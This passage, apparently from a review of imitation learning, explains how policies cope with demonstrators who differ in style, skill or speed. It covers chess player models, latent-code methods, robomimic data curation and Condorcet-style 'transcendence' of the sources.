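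Pesaran, Shin and Smith (1999), in *Pooled mean group estimation of dynamic heterogeneous panels*, proposed a compromise in which people share the same long-run relationship but may approach it differently. Chudik, Pesaran and Smith (2023), in *Pooled Bewley Estimator of Long Run Relationships in Dynamic Heterogenous Panels*, give a simple version:

change in yᵢ = cᵢ − αᵢ(yᵢ − βx) + noise

Both y and x on the right side of the equation are values from the previous period. If y is a car's position and x is the center of the lane, the shared β describes where drivers are heading, and each driver's αᵢ is how fast they correct. This **pooled mean-group** method suits drivers who all return to the center, but not cyclists who head for opposite sides of a bollard.

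Chudik and colleagues also found that, in samples of realistic size, this method and three others too often show an effect that isn't there. The choice of method can change a conclusion. In data on consumption in rich countries, the pooled mean-group estimate of inflation's long-run effect was negative, while their new method showed no clear effect.

For imitation, only the first half of the mean-group procedure may be useful, which is fitting a separate model to each demonstrator, as Sammut and colleagues did with their autopilots. Averaging the models would produce a controller with a persistence of 0.4, which would drive like neither of the two drivers.

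### What the demonstrations must contain

A "period" in these results is one choice by a person whose other choices are also on record. If a cycle path has ten bollards, a single run contains ten choices by the same cyclist. A developer can then look for types without knowing anyone's identity, as long as the data show which steps belong to the same run. If the path has only one bollard, each run contains one choice, so the developer needs identity labels to link runs by the same person, and at least three runs per person to recover two types without further information.

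A training table that doesn't show which run or demonstrator each action came from is like a survey with one observation per person, even if the original recordings were long enough to reveal the types.

The number of steps in a demonstration can overstate how much it reveals about the demonstrator's type, because many steps only continue an earlier choice. A flight with 1,000 control actions may contain only a few decisions about how to hold altitude. Types are also harder to estimate when actions depend on more of the past. If there are two possible actions and each depends on the last ten, the action probabilities must be estimated for 1,024 possible recent histories for each type.

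The recordings must also include situations where the types behave differently, like the years after corn. A hundred runs along an empty path don't show which side a cyclist prefers. The three-period result also assumes that any situation can follow any other. A robot arm's steps don't meet this condition, because the arm can't jump from one side of a table to the other between steps. Treating each run, or each major decision, as a period may come closer to meeting it.

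Given these requirements, different datasets may need different methods. Imitation researchers use versions of several of these methods when they give a policy the demonstrator's identity or an inferred style.

| What the data contain | Suitable method | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity labels and many runs per person | Fixed effects, or a separate fit for each person | Each person's style stays the same |
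| Identity labels and a few runs per person | Random coefficients or a finite mixture | The shape of the distribution, or a small number of types |
| No identity labels, but several revealing choices in each run | A finite mixture fitted to whole runs | A small number of types and limited memory |
| No identity labels and one revealing choice per run | None can recover the types from these choices alone | |

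## The view that the policy should know whom it is copying

Supporters of this view give the policy an extra input, such as the demonstrator's identity or a few numbers that describe the demonstrator's style. Researchers call this **conditioning**. Suppose half the cyclists in a dataset pass a bollard on the left and half on the right. The data looks contradictory only because it leaves out who was riding. If each record also named the cyclist, and each cyclist always kept to one side, even a regression policy would clear the bollard, because it would average only actions that pass on the same side.

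There is an exact limit to how much it can help. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, adding the demonstrator's identity lowers the average negative log-likelihood by

I = average of log [πᵢ(a|s) / π(a|s)]

where πᵢ is the demonstrator's own policy, π is the pooled policy, and the average runs over all the records. Information theorists call I the conditional mutual information between the action and the person. For the two cyclists, naming the rider raises the probability of each recorded action from 1/2 to 1, so I is log 2, or 0.69 nats per bollard. If every cyclist instead picks a side at random each day, names don't help and I is zero.

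### Chess players under their own names

Chess is the best place to measure this, because websites such as Lichess store millions of games with the players' account names. The usual pooled model is Maia, a family of neural networks that predict human moves. Each of the nine original networks learned from players in a narrow band of playing strength, measured by rating. Comparing a model of one player with the Maia network closest to that player's rating shows how much knowing the player's identity improves prediction beyond knowing their skill.

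McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, made a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 players and continued training it on that player's games. The personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the nearest Maia at predicting their players' moves. This lead lasted throughout the game, and almost no position from the 15th move onward had appeared in training, so memorized openings don't explain it.

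The researchers then ran all 400 models on 100 games by a single player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. It belonged to the right player 98% of the time. When they used only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, the figure rose to 99%. People's mistakes in chess are therefore partly a lasting trait.

Copying and retraining a whole network takes a lot of data from each person. An alternative is to train one network for everyone and give each person an **embedding**, a short list of numbers that the network receives along with the situation. Training minimizes

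−Σᵢ Σₛ log π(a | s, eᵢ; φ)

over the shared weights φ and every person's embedding eᵢ. Everyone's records shape φ, but only person i's records shape eᵢ. To add a new person, the developer can leave φ alone and fit just one new embedding.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, used this approach with Maia-2, a single network that covers all ratings. They first trained it on "prototype" players with long histories. For each new player, a second network found the prototypes who played most similarly, and the new player's embedding started as a weighted average of theirs. The table shows how often the models predicted the player's move. The two studies used different players and positions, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns of each row.

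| What the researchers fitted to each player | Games by that player | Pooled model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (McIlroy-Young and colleagues) | 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Whole network | 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| Whole network | 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Embedding only (Tang and colleagues) | 20 | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| Embedding only | 500 | 51.5% | 53.7% |

With 1,000 games, the retrained network did worse than the pooled one, probably because it overfitted. It needed 5,000 games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. An embedding helped after 20 games, but another 480 added little. When Tang and colleagues also let the shared weights change for each player, accuracy fell slightly with 20 games and rose slightly with 500. Econometricians face the same choice between estimating a lot about each person and relying on data from everyone else.

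*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 47,864 chess players. Each player has a "style vector" of 256 numbers that controls how the network mixes 32 shared adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 54.4% for the pooled network. The adapted network came within one percentage point of separately retrained models while using about 1% as much computation per player. Adding the adapters also made the network about a third larger and involved more training, so knowing the player's identity may not account for the whole gain.

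The researchers also merged two players' games and fitted one style vector to them, as if one person had played them all. The result was close to the average of the two players' own vectors. In one example, a model with an averaged vector fell between the two players on measures such as how much danger it created around the king. Omi and colleagues describe such a style as human-like but never seen before. So omitting the names produced a composite whose style was roughly predictable from its sources.

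Knowing a player's identity helps less with the strongest players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted embeddings for 16 leading players of the 20th century. Average accuracy in predicting moves rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and it fell for three of the players. They argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style because a person may play different moves in the same position. The embeddings helped more on their own measure, which compares distributions of moves. Adding a search procedure improved results on that measure further but cut accuracy to 26.3%, and they warn that the measure may partly reward smoother distributions.

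*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) studied eight current grandmasters. Each player's own embedding predicted their moves better than any of the other seven did. But it improved on a model of elite players in general by only 0.007 nats per move, which raises the probability of the actual move by about 0.7%. Another grandmaster's embedding still gave about a third of that improvement, so that part was not specific to the player. For Tang and colleagues' amateurs, the improvement was about 0.05 nats with 20 games.

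Knowing who is playing barely helps to predict the next move, but the evidence accumulates over many moves, so an observer can still identify the player with near certainty. In Hanna's study, the right embedding improved predictions by about 0.004 nats per move over a wrong one. Over 100 games of 40 moves each, that adds up to about 17 nats, which makes the right player more than 20 million times as likely as the wrong one.

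The leading pooled model, Maia-3, still has no input for the player's identity. It receives the position and both players' ratings. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced the model, and *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves.

### When the names are missing

If the runs aren't labeled with the demonstrators' names, a developer can look for hidden types of demonstrator, provided that each run contains several choices that help distinguish the types. The expectation-maximization algorithm, described earlier for survey data, also works with policies. Each component policy trains on all the runs, with each run weighted by the probability that the component produced it.

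Suppose the cycle path has ten bollards, and two equally common components start out passing on the left with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. For a run with ten passes on the left, the first component is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the second, so it gets 98% of the weight. After one update, it passes on the left with probability 0.98. But if the path has only one bollard, the first component gets 60% of the weight for each pass on the left and 40% for each pass on the right, so the update returns 0.6 and the estimates never change. The same happens with ten bollards if the developer assigns each step to a component separately, so the type has to stay fixed for the whole run.

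InfoGAIL, which Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2017, draws a code c at random before each run and keeps it until the end. It builds on adversarial imitation, in which a network D tries to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrators' and the policy tries to prevent this. A further network, Q, tries to guess the code from the run. The objective is

min over π and Q, max over D: E_policy[log D(s,a)] + E_demonstrators[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L − λ₂H(π)

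L = E[log Q(c|run)] + H(c)

H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, H(c) is the entropy of the code, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. L never exceeds the mutual information between the code and the run, so raising L forces the code to affect what the policy does.

With two equally likely codes, H(c) is 0.69. If the policy ignores the code, Q does no better than chance, E[log Q] is −0.69, and L is zero. If the policy always goes left under one code and right under the other, Q is always correct and L is 0.69. Both policies match the pooled frequencies at every bollard, so only L favors the consistent one. In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues found that the codes came to correspond to different styles, such as passing on the left and passing on the right.

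However, the objective does not guarantee that codes correspond to people. One code could mean "left at odd-numbered bollards, right at even-numbered ones", and the other the reverse. This assignment also matches the frequencies at every bollard and lets Q identify the code perfectly, but neither cyclist rides like that. D receives only individual pairs of situation and action, so it can't detect the difference.

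Paleja and Gombolay instead infer an embedding ω while watching a person act. After each action, they adjust ω to make that action more likely, and leave the network's other weights alone:

ω ← ω − η · ∂(loss)/∂ω

where η sets the size of the adjustment. For example, let the probability of passing on the left be 1/(1 + e^(−2ω)), with ω starting at 0 and η equal to 0.5. After one pass on the left, ω is 0.5 and the predicted probability of another is 73%. After two it is 82%, and after three it is 87%.

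In one test, simulated experts each used one of three hidden rules to schedule 20 tasks. Once it had more than three training schedules, a version that relied on an ordinary network until the embedding settled predicted the experts' choices better than several alternatives, including a separate network for each cluster of data. With human players of the strategy game StarCraft II, the embedding reduced prediction error by almost 10% relative to an ordinary network, while a network with memory but no embedding reduced it by about 1%. However, an embedding learned from a player's actions made a second network worse at estimating how well the player's game was going, so embeddings may not describe people in a way that carries over to other tasks.

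### When demonstrators differ in skill

Some methods ask how good each demonstrator is, not what style they have. ILEED, which Mark Beliaev and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates one good policy and each person's expertise together. According to *Imitating the Imperfect*, it treats suboptimal behavior as choosing uniformly at random. With a fixed list of actions, this means

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) · π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions)

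where ρᵢ(s) is person i's expertise in situation s, between 0 and 1. The method chooses π and every ρᵢ to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Someone can therefore count as an expert at takeoff and a novice at landing.

This works well if good demonstrators agree and poor ones err at random, but it treats differences in style as differences in skill. Suppose the two cyclists contribute equally. If π gives each side probability 1/2, the average loss is 0.69. If π always goes left, with expertise 1 for the left-hand cyclist and 0 for the other, the loss is 0 on half the records and 0.69 on the rest, an average of 0.35. The model therefore fits best when it treats one cyclist as an expert and the other as random, although both ride perfectly. If one side is more common in the data, π learns to take that side.

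*Imitating the Imperfect* also assumes one good way of acting, but allows bad behavior to follow a pattern. A network estimates f(s,a), the probability that action a, recorded in state s, came from the good policy. The records aren't labeled good or bad, so the network learns by predicting which demonstrator produced each one. Suppose two people contribute equally, and the good policy produced 90% of one person's records and 10% of the other's. A good action then has a 90% chance of coming from the first person, and a bad one has a 10% chance. These percentages are each person's expertise, and they start as random guesses. The method trains the network, resets each person's expertise to the share of their records with f above 0.5, and repeats.

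The expertise estimates may all become nearly equal, in which case the researchers start again with new guesses. The method may also swap good and bad, because replacing every expertise level α with 1 − α and every f with 1 − f can fit the records equally well. The researchers can't tell from the records alone which version is right, so they asked an expert to check five records and found that one was enough.

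In the second stage, the agent practices in a simulator, with −log(1 − f) as its reward, while f continues to train. The tests covered four simulated movement tasks, each with six artificial demonstrators that supplied 5,000 records apiece. Each demonstrator was a different mixture of records from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. The table shows average scores when the share of good records ranged from 10% to 90%.

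| Simulated body | Plain cloning | ILEED | New method | Adversarial imitation using only good records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

Plain cloning scored far below the average quality of its data (4,016 for the ant), which an exact clone would have matched. The new method outscored plain cloning and ILEED partly because it practiced, while they learned only from the records. But adversarial imitation on all the records also practiced and scored only 1,387 on the ant, so separating good records from bad clearly mattered too.

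The expertise estimates were accurate to within 0.004 when the demonstrators differed widely. But when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's records were good, the estimates for the ant ranged from 15% to 25%. The second stage corrected most of the resulting errors, but the researchers had set the share of records it treated as good to the true average. On the ant, setting this share to 20% when the true figure was 10% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. Someone with real demonstrations of unknown quality would not know the true share.

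### One policy with an extra input, or several policies

A **mixture policy** keeps several component policies and selects one of them for each run or step. Conditioning uses a single policy and changes its input. The two approaches differ mainly in how much one demonstrator's data helps in imitating another, and in how they handle a new demonstrator.

| | Separate model for each person | Shared policy with a recorded identity | Shared policy with an inferred code | Mixture of learned types |
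|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Identity | Identity | None, if runs are revealing enough | None, if runs are revealing enough |
| Sharing between people | Only through a common starting model | Everyone trains the shared weights | Everyone trains the shared weights | Mostly within a type |
| A new person | Needs a new model | Needs a new embedding | The policy infers a code | Gets the closest type, or a blend |
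| Typical failure | Overfitting | Poor embeddings for people with few records | The policy ignores the code | Some components go unused |

Paleja and Gombolay object to splitting the data into clusters because each model then learns from less of it, even about rules that everyone follows. Someone who falls between two types may also not fit any cluster. Tang and colleagues' prototypes address this by blending embeddings, and Omi and colleagues' adapters do so by giving each person a different mixture of shared parts. But the parts may be hard to interpret. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which describes a chess model that routes between components by player, notes that adapters trained together have no predefined meaning.

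Components go unused because small early differences reinforce themselves. A component that fits slightly worse gets less weight, so it is trained on fewer runs and falls further behind. A shared policy can also leave its code unused if its memory already holds the same information. If the memory records that the policy passed the first bollard on the left, the code adds nothing at the second, so it can help only with the first choice. InfoGAIL's extra term is one way to keep the code in use.

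### Choosing a type when the policy acts

A conditioned policy needs the extra input before it can act. A developer can supply the same demonstrator's embedding every time, which keeps the agent consistent but leaves it with few demonstrations of situations that person rarely met. In the earlier example, the careful driver drifted onto the verge once in 100 trips. A policy conditioned on that driver should brake gently there, but it has only one example of how to do so.

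One of Hanna's methods predicted a grandmaster's moves worse with another player's embedding than with no embedding. Similarly, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that models of individual players predicted other people's moves less well than Maia, which was trained on many players' games.

Hanna then removed the eight grandmasters' real games against one another from the training data and had models of the players play each other. For each pair, Hanna compared how often openings appeared in the simulated and real games, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.555 with generic models and 0.437 with the right embeddings. Across all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight embeddings, the average was 0.580, and the right assignment was the closest. Small samples of real games account for part of the improvement over the generic models, but they don't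 explain why the right assignment was closest.

There isn't always a safe neutral setting, either. When Tang and colleagues gave their prototype-trained network an embedding for the player's rating alone, its accuracy was 50.1%, below the original pooled network's 51.5%. Averaging everyone's embeddings is no safer. In the example with ω, a left-hand and a right-hand cyclist average to 0, and the policy then chooses a side at random at every bollard.

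The policy can preserve the variety in the data by picking a demonstrator at random before each run and imitating that person until the run ends. Picking the best demonstrator requires some measure of success, since the records alone may not be enough to tell experts from novices.

If the agent works with a person, it can infer the type from the person's actions, although its own first few actions may rest on a bad guess. This is harder when two agents are each waiting to see what the other does. *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of robots on demonstrations with several valid ways to coordinate. Each robot had its own diffusion policy and chose its actions without communicating. If two such robots independently choose left or right with equal probability, they disagree half the time, even if each copies its own demonstrations perfectly.

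In a simulated task, two agents had to swap places around an obstacle. Diffusion policies that weren't given the other agent's position collided in 52 of 100 runs, almost always with each other. Policies that were given it collided in 15. Ordinary cloning failed in 98, mostly by averaging the routes and hitting the obstacle. Both kinds of diffusion policy used the same combined training loss, so the improvement came from being able to respond to the other agent.

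The researchers also trained two real robot arms to carry a basket past an obstacle, using eight demonstrations of passing on each side. The arms sometimes began by moving in opposite directions but settled on the same side after replanning, and they succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Dong and colleagues warn that in highly symmetric settings, agents may still choose incompatible modes and collide or stall. Giving both arms the same code at the start would prevent this but would require the communication that the method was designed to avoid.

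## The view that demonstrations should be made compatible before pooling

Developers can change the demonstrations instead of giving the policy a richer model of actions or an extra input for the demonstrator. If every cyclist in a dataset passes the bollard on the left, even a regression policy clears it without names or latent codes. Developers can get such a dataset by asking people to do the task in the same way, or by recording them freely and keeping only the runs that agree. The main argument for this approach is that instructing an operator takes little effort, while modeling disagreement requires several revealing choices from each person and can still fail.

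### Six operators and a square nut

The standard test bed for this view is robomimic, introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people operated simulated robot arms remotely and recorded 50 demonstrations each per task. They were divided into "better", "okay" and "worse" groups of two. One experienced operator also recorded 200 demonstrations per task. The table shows the best success rates that policies reached during training on the square-nut task.

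| Source of the demonstrations | Number | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| The two "better" operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The "better" and "worse" operators | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Three hundred demonstrations from six people were less useful than 200 from one person. The six were less skilled on average as well as more varied, so this comparison can't separate the effect of poor demonstrations from that of conflicting ones. Whether extra data helps depends on the policy as well as the people. Adding the 100 demonstrations from the "worse" operators to those from the "better" pair lowered success by 12 points for plain cloning but raised it by 7 points for the policy with memory.

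### Steering new demonstrators

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, developed a way to steer new demonstrators toward an existing policy. They train five networks on a first person's demonstrations. Where the five nearly agree on what to do, the situation counts as familiar, and a newcomer's action gets the score

compatibility = 1 − min(error / λ, 1)

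where the error is the squared difference between the newcomer's action and the networks' prediction, and λ is a threshold. With λ at 0.4, the value for the square-nut task, an error of 0.1 gives a score of 0.75, and any error of 0.4 or more gives 0. In an unfamiliar situation every action scores 1, because the policy has no settled behavior there to contradict.

The researchers first used the score as a filter. A policy trained on 50 square-nut demonstrations succeeded in 38.7% of runs. Adding 50 more from the same person raised this to 54.3%, while adding 50 from one of the "okay" operators lowered it to 27.3%. Filtering out that operator's incompatible actions brought success back to 37.3%, close to the original rate. The filter helped less on a task of putting a hammer in a drawer. Adding one operator's demonstrations cut success from 24.7% to 8%, and adding another's cut it to 4%. Filtering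 improved only the first result, to 12%. A mixture density network with one component per operator did not solve the problem either.

The score was more useful while people were still recording. Newcomers watched five of the first person's runs, and an indicator turned red whenever they departed from that person's style. If more than 5% of a demonstration's steps scored 0, the system rejected it and replayed the worst parts next to a similar run by the first person.

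On a real robot that slid a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, the first person's 15 demonstrations gave a success rate of 60%. Adding five from an uninstructed newcomer lowered it to 30% on average, and adding five from the same newcomer with the feedback raised it to 85%. The guided demonstrations were longer than the unguided ones (278 steps against 264) and closer to the first person's 307, so faster work doesn't explain the improvement. But there were only four newcomers, and all of them recorded without guidance first, so practice may account for part of the gain. The difference was much smaller in a simulated task with 16 people assigned at random, where the success rate was 15.7% with guidance and 9.6% without, against 13.3% for the original policy.

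### The price of pooling

These experiments show that some people's data can hurt, but they don't separate the harm of mixing people from the harm of their individual weaknesses. Guo and colleagues set out to measure the harm of mixing. They use the **data multiple**, which is how many times as many demonstrations one training set needs as another for its policies to reach the same success rate. They trained policies on 12 to 100 demonstrations and plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. If two sources give parallel lines, the horizontal distance between them is the logarithm of the multiple.

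On the square-nut task, with robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, a set from the two "worse" operators needs 1.55 times as many demonstrations as a set from the two "better" ones. So about 62 of theirs do the work of 40. If each demonstration kept this value in a mixed set, a set with a share *p* of "worse" demonstrations would have a multiple *k* given by

1/k = (1 − p) + p/1.55

For an equal mixture, *k* is 1.22, which Guo and colleagues call the additive prediction. The measured multiple was 1.37, so the mixed set needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted (95% interval 6% to 21%). On a second task, moving a can into a bin, it needed 9% more than predicted (1% to 17%).

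The researchers also gave the same policies more time.

| Time limit | All "worse" | Equal mixture, predicted | Equal mixture, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.18 |

Most of the "worse" operators' disadvantage disappears with longer time limits, because the policies trained on their data were mainly slow. The extra penalty from mixing stays at about 13% throughout. By 100 seconds, the mixed set is estimated to fall behind even the all-"worse" set, consistent with the success rates reported earlier for 100 demonstrations (47% for the mixed set and 52% for the all-"worse" set). With 24 demonstrations, the two kinds of policy were level at this time limit.

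Giving one group more weight cannot by itself produce this order, because any weighted combination would fall between the two groups. The researchers still checked whether unequal weighting was responsible, since the "worse" demonstrations are nearly twice as long and so supplied 66% of the training sequences in an equal mixture. When they retrained with every demonstration drawn equally often, the extra penalty was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual sampling.

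Pooling the two "better" operators also hurt performance, as the earlier comparison at 40 demonstrations showed. Their pooled set needed about 40% more demonstrations (17% to 68%) than the average of the two operators alone.

These data don't clearly show that some pairs of operators are more compatible than others. With 100 demonstrations, two of the four pairings of a "better" and a "worse" operator needed about 30% more than the additive prediction, and one needed about 15% fewer. But one "worse" operator's demonstrations were individually much more useful than the other's. When a comparison valued each operator's demonstrations separately and applied the penalty seen in the "better" pair to every pair, none of the four clearly departed from the prediction.

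The study doesn't identify the cause of the drop in performance. Conflicting actions could explain it, but so could a difference in speed. The policy may also learn each person's way of working less well because a pooled set of 40 contains only 20 examples of each. An identity label might remove a conflict, but it would not supply the missing 20 examples. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy with such a label, so their results don't show whether it would help.

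The results also don't justify discarding existing data. Adding "worse" demonstrations to a "better" set of the same size raised success at all four sizes tested, and adding 40 "worse" demonstrations helped about as much as adding 18 "better" ones. The case against "worse" demonstrations is stronger when a team is deciding whom to hire, because they also take longer to record. Building a new set from the "worse" operators is cheaper only if they earn less than a third of the others' hourly pay.

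### Removing differences in speed

Demonstrations can be made compatible without all following the same route. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that differences in path are often worth keeping, while differences in speed mostly interfere with learning. If two people follow the same path at different speeds, their next ten steps from the same point end in different places, so a policy that predicts ten steps at a time is trained on two different targets for the same situation.

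The correction trains a small network to predict from the camera images how much movement a chunk typically contains. It then lengthens or shortens each recorded chunk to match. Suppose a fast operator covers 10 cm in ten steps, a slow one covers 6 cm, and the network predicts 8 cm. The correction takes eight steps from the fast recording and about 13 from the slow one, and resamples both to ten. This deliberately averages the operators' speeds, which usually produces a sensible action. Averaging positions can fail, because the average of a cyclist's paths to the left and right of a bollard may run straight into it.

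Shi and colleagues tested the correction on GO-1, a large robot model, using four tasks scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53 when they corrected both the general training data and the task-specific data. Without the correction, they had needed 2.5 times as much general training data to get the same gain. In a separate test on wiping a table and making a sandwich, 60 corrected demonstrations worked better than 120 uncorrected ones.

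The correction also removes day-to-day variation in each person's speed, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of mixing people. The correction is unsuitable for tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill, and it leaves pointless pauses in the data. Still, speed is a plausible cause of the drop in performance that Guo and colleagues measured. Even their two "better" operators seem to have worked at different speeds, since policies trained on each one alone took a median of 7.6 and 11.2 seconds to succeed.

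### Unequal shares

Demonstrations can be compatible and still teach a policy badly, if some behaviors are rare. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, analyze data in which each behavior occurs in its own set of situations, such as reaching left for objects on the left and right for objects on the right. Let ρᵢ be the share of the records that show behavior i. In a simple model where the action is θ times the situation, and behavior i has its own value θᵢ, cloning learns

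θ = ρ₁θ₁ + … + ρₖθₖ

If two behaviors have values of 1 and 3 and shares of 90% and 10%, the policy learns their weighted average, 1.2. A more flexible policy could learn both exactly, since they never occur in the same situation. But if training stops at an average loss L, the loss on behavior i, whose share is ρᵢ, can be as high as L/ρᵢ, which is ten times the average for a behavior with a 10% share.

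In a simulated test, a robot had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. Parekh and colleagues cut the demonstrations for one position from 21 to 9 and added the difference to the other two. Whichever position they cut, the robot succeeded less often there. Repeating the rare demonstrations until all positions had equal weight mostly restored performance, but not for blocks on the right. A switch often got in the way there, and the policy needed new demonstrations.

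More elaborate methods adjust the weights according to how badly the policy fits each behavior. One of these, Remix, gives more weight to behaviors on which the policy does worse than a reference policy. This can backfire when the bad demonstrations are also hard to fit. In a picking dataset where a third of the demonstrations were poor, Remix gave them 53% of the weight. Parekh and colleagues' method, which first estimates the lowest loss achievable on each behavior, gave them 6%.

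Balancing can also work against compatibility when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If 90% of the cyclists pass the bollard on the left (−1) and 10% on the right (+1), a regression policy outputs −0.8, which may just clear it. Giving both groups equal weight moves the output to 0, which steers the agent into the bollard.

### Selecting from a finished dataset

After demonstrations have been recorded, a developer can still score them and train on the best. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, start with a few trusted demonstrations. For each recorded step, they calculate how training on it would change the network's weights, compare this with the change that would best fit each trusted step, and use the closest match as the step's score. They then average the scores over each run and keep the highest-scoring runs. On real robots, this raised the success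 rate by up to 30 percentage points over methods that look for runs resembling the trusted ones. But their simulated test mixed 100 successful runs with 100 failures, so the method had to find mistakes in that test rather than reconcile the demonstrations of competent people.

*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test, using the successful demonstrations from all six robomimic operators. It compares several methods of selecting a subset against random selection. One method, CUPID, runs a trained policy and estimates how much each demonstration influenced the policy's success (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026). The table shows success rates for diffusion policies on the square-nut task. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%.

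| Demonstrations kept | 75 | 150 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Highest CUPID score | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most varied paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations clearly beat keeping a random half, but not using the full dataset. No method significantly beat the full dataset on any task after correction for multiple comparisons, although the data don't rule out gains of several points. The outcome also depended on how the researchers tested the policies. Under their original procedure, keeping the shortest 225 demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they changed which checkpoint they reported, the number of test runs and the random seed for testing, the same training runs gave 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% with the shortest 225.

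The 75 shortest demonstrations came mostly from operators of one skill level, with 60 from the "better" group and three from the "worse". They did no better than a random 75, perhaps because short demonstrations also contain fewer steps to learn from. The selection for varied paths did poorly, but it kept 51 "worse" demonstrations and only two "better" ones, so its result doesn't clearly show that variety hurts. Skill doesn't explain every difference, though, because two other selections matched each other in how many demonstrations they took from each skill group, yet one gave 47% success and the other 58%.

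### Lost alternatives and the choice of standard

Like mode collapse, selection can discard behavior that the policy will later need, such as passing on the right when a fallen branch blocks the left. The robomimic tasks do not block the usual route, so losing the alternative does not lower a policy's score. Lee and colleagues saw a similar loss in preliminary experiments when they selected individual steps. They got many near-identical grasping moments and lost reaching motions and alternative strategies that worked, so they now select whole runs.

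The compatibility score of Gandhi and colleagues has a partial safeguard. A blocked path may differ enough from the situations the first person's policy was trained on that the score would accept a pass on the right. But someone has to record a demonstration with a blocked path, and people who have learned to avoid the red indicator may not think to do so.

The other difficulty is deciding whose behavior everyone else should match. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the first dataset as the standard. If the first person pours the cereal before the milk, the system will guide every later demonstrator to do the same, whatever they prefer. Relying on a few trusted demonstrations can have a similar effect, and keeping the shortest runs favors people who work quickly. Methods that estimate expertise can also treat a minority's style as error. This hardly matters for how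 a robot approaches a nut, but it does matter for how a household robot prepares somebody's breakfast.

A developer can avoid both problems by collecting a separate, internally consistent set of demonstrations for each way of doing the task. This approach still requires conditioning, because the policy needs an input that indicates which set to follow.

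## The view that the composite can be better than its sources

Choosing compatible demonstrators is meant to remove disagreement between them. Supporters of the composite argue that much of this disagreement consists of mistakes, which pooling the demonstrations can cancel out. If so, a policy that resembles none of its demonstrators may be better than they are. However, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an imitating agent is not generally meant to outperform the expert it copies.

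The argument goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three judges each reach the right verdict 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are, which has probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With five judges the figure rises to 83.7%, and with eleven to 92.2%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs the most votes, even if that is less than a majority.

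### Counting the votes

A policy trained on the three judges' verdicts reaches 78.4% only if it gives the most common answer to each question. If it samples its answers instead, it is in effect picking a judge at random each time, so it is right 70% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Transcendence* (2024). They say a model "transcends" its sources if it scores higher than the best of them. If the sources all face the same mix of situations and are equally likely to have supplied any given record, an exact clone that samples its actions can't transcend them, because it only matches their average score.

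A developer can change this by lowering the temperature τ, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At 0.1, the first rises above 0.99. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that sampling beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most likely action also beats the best expert.

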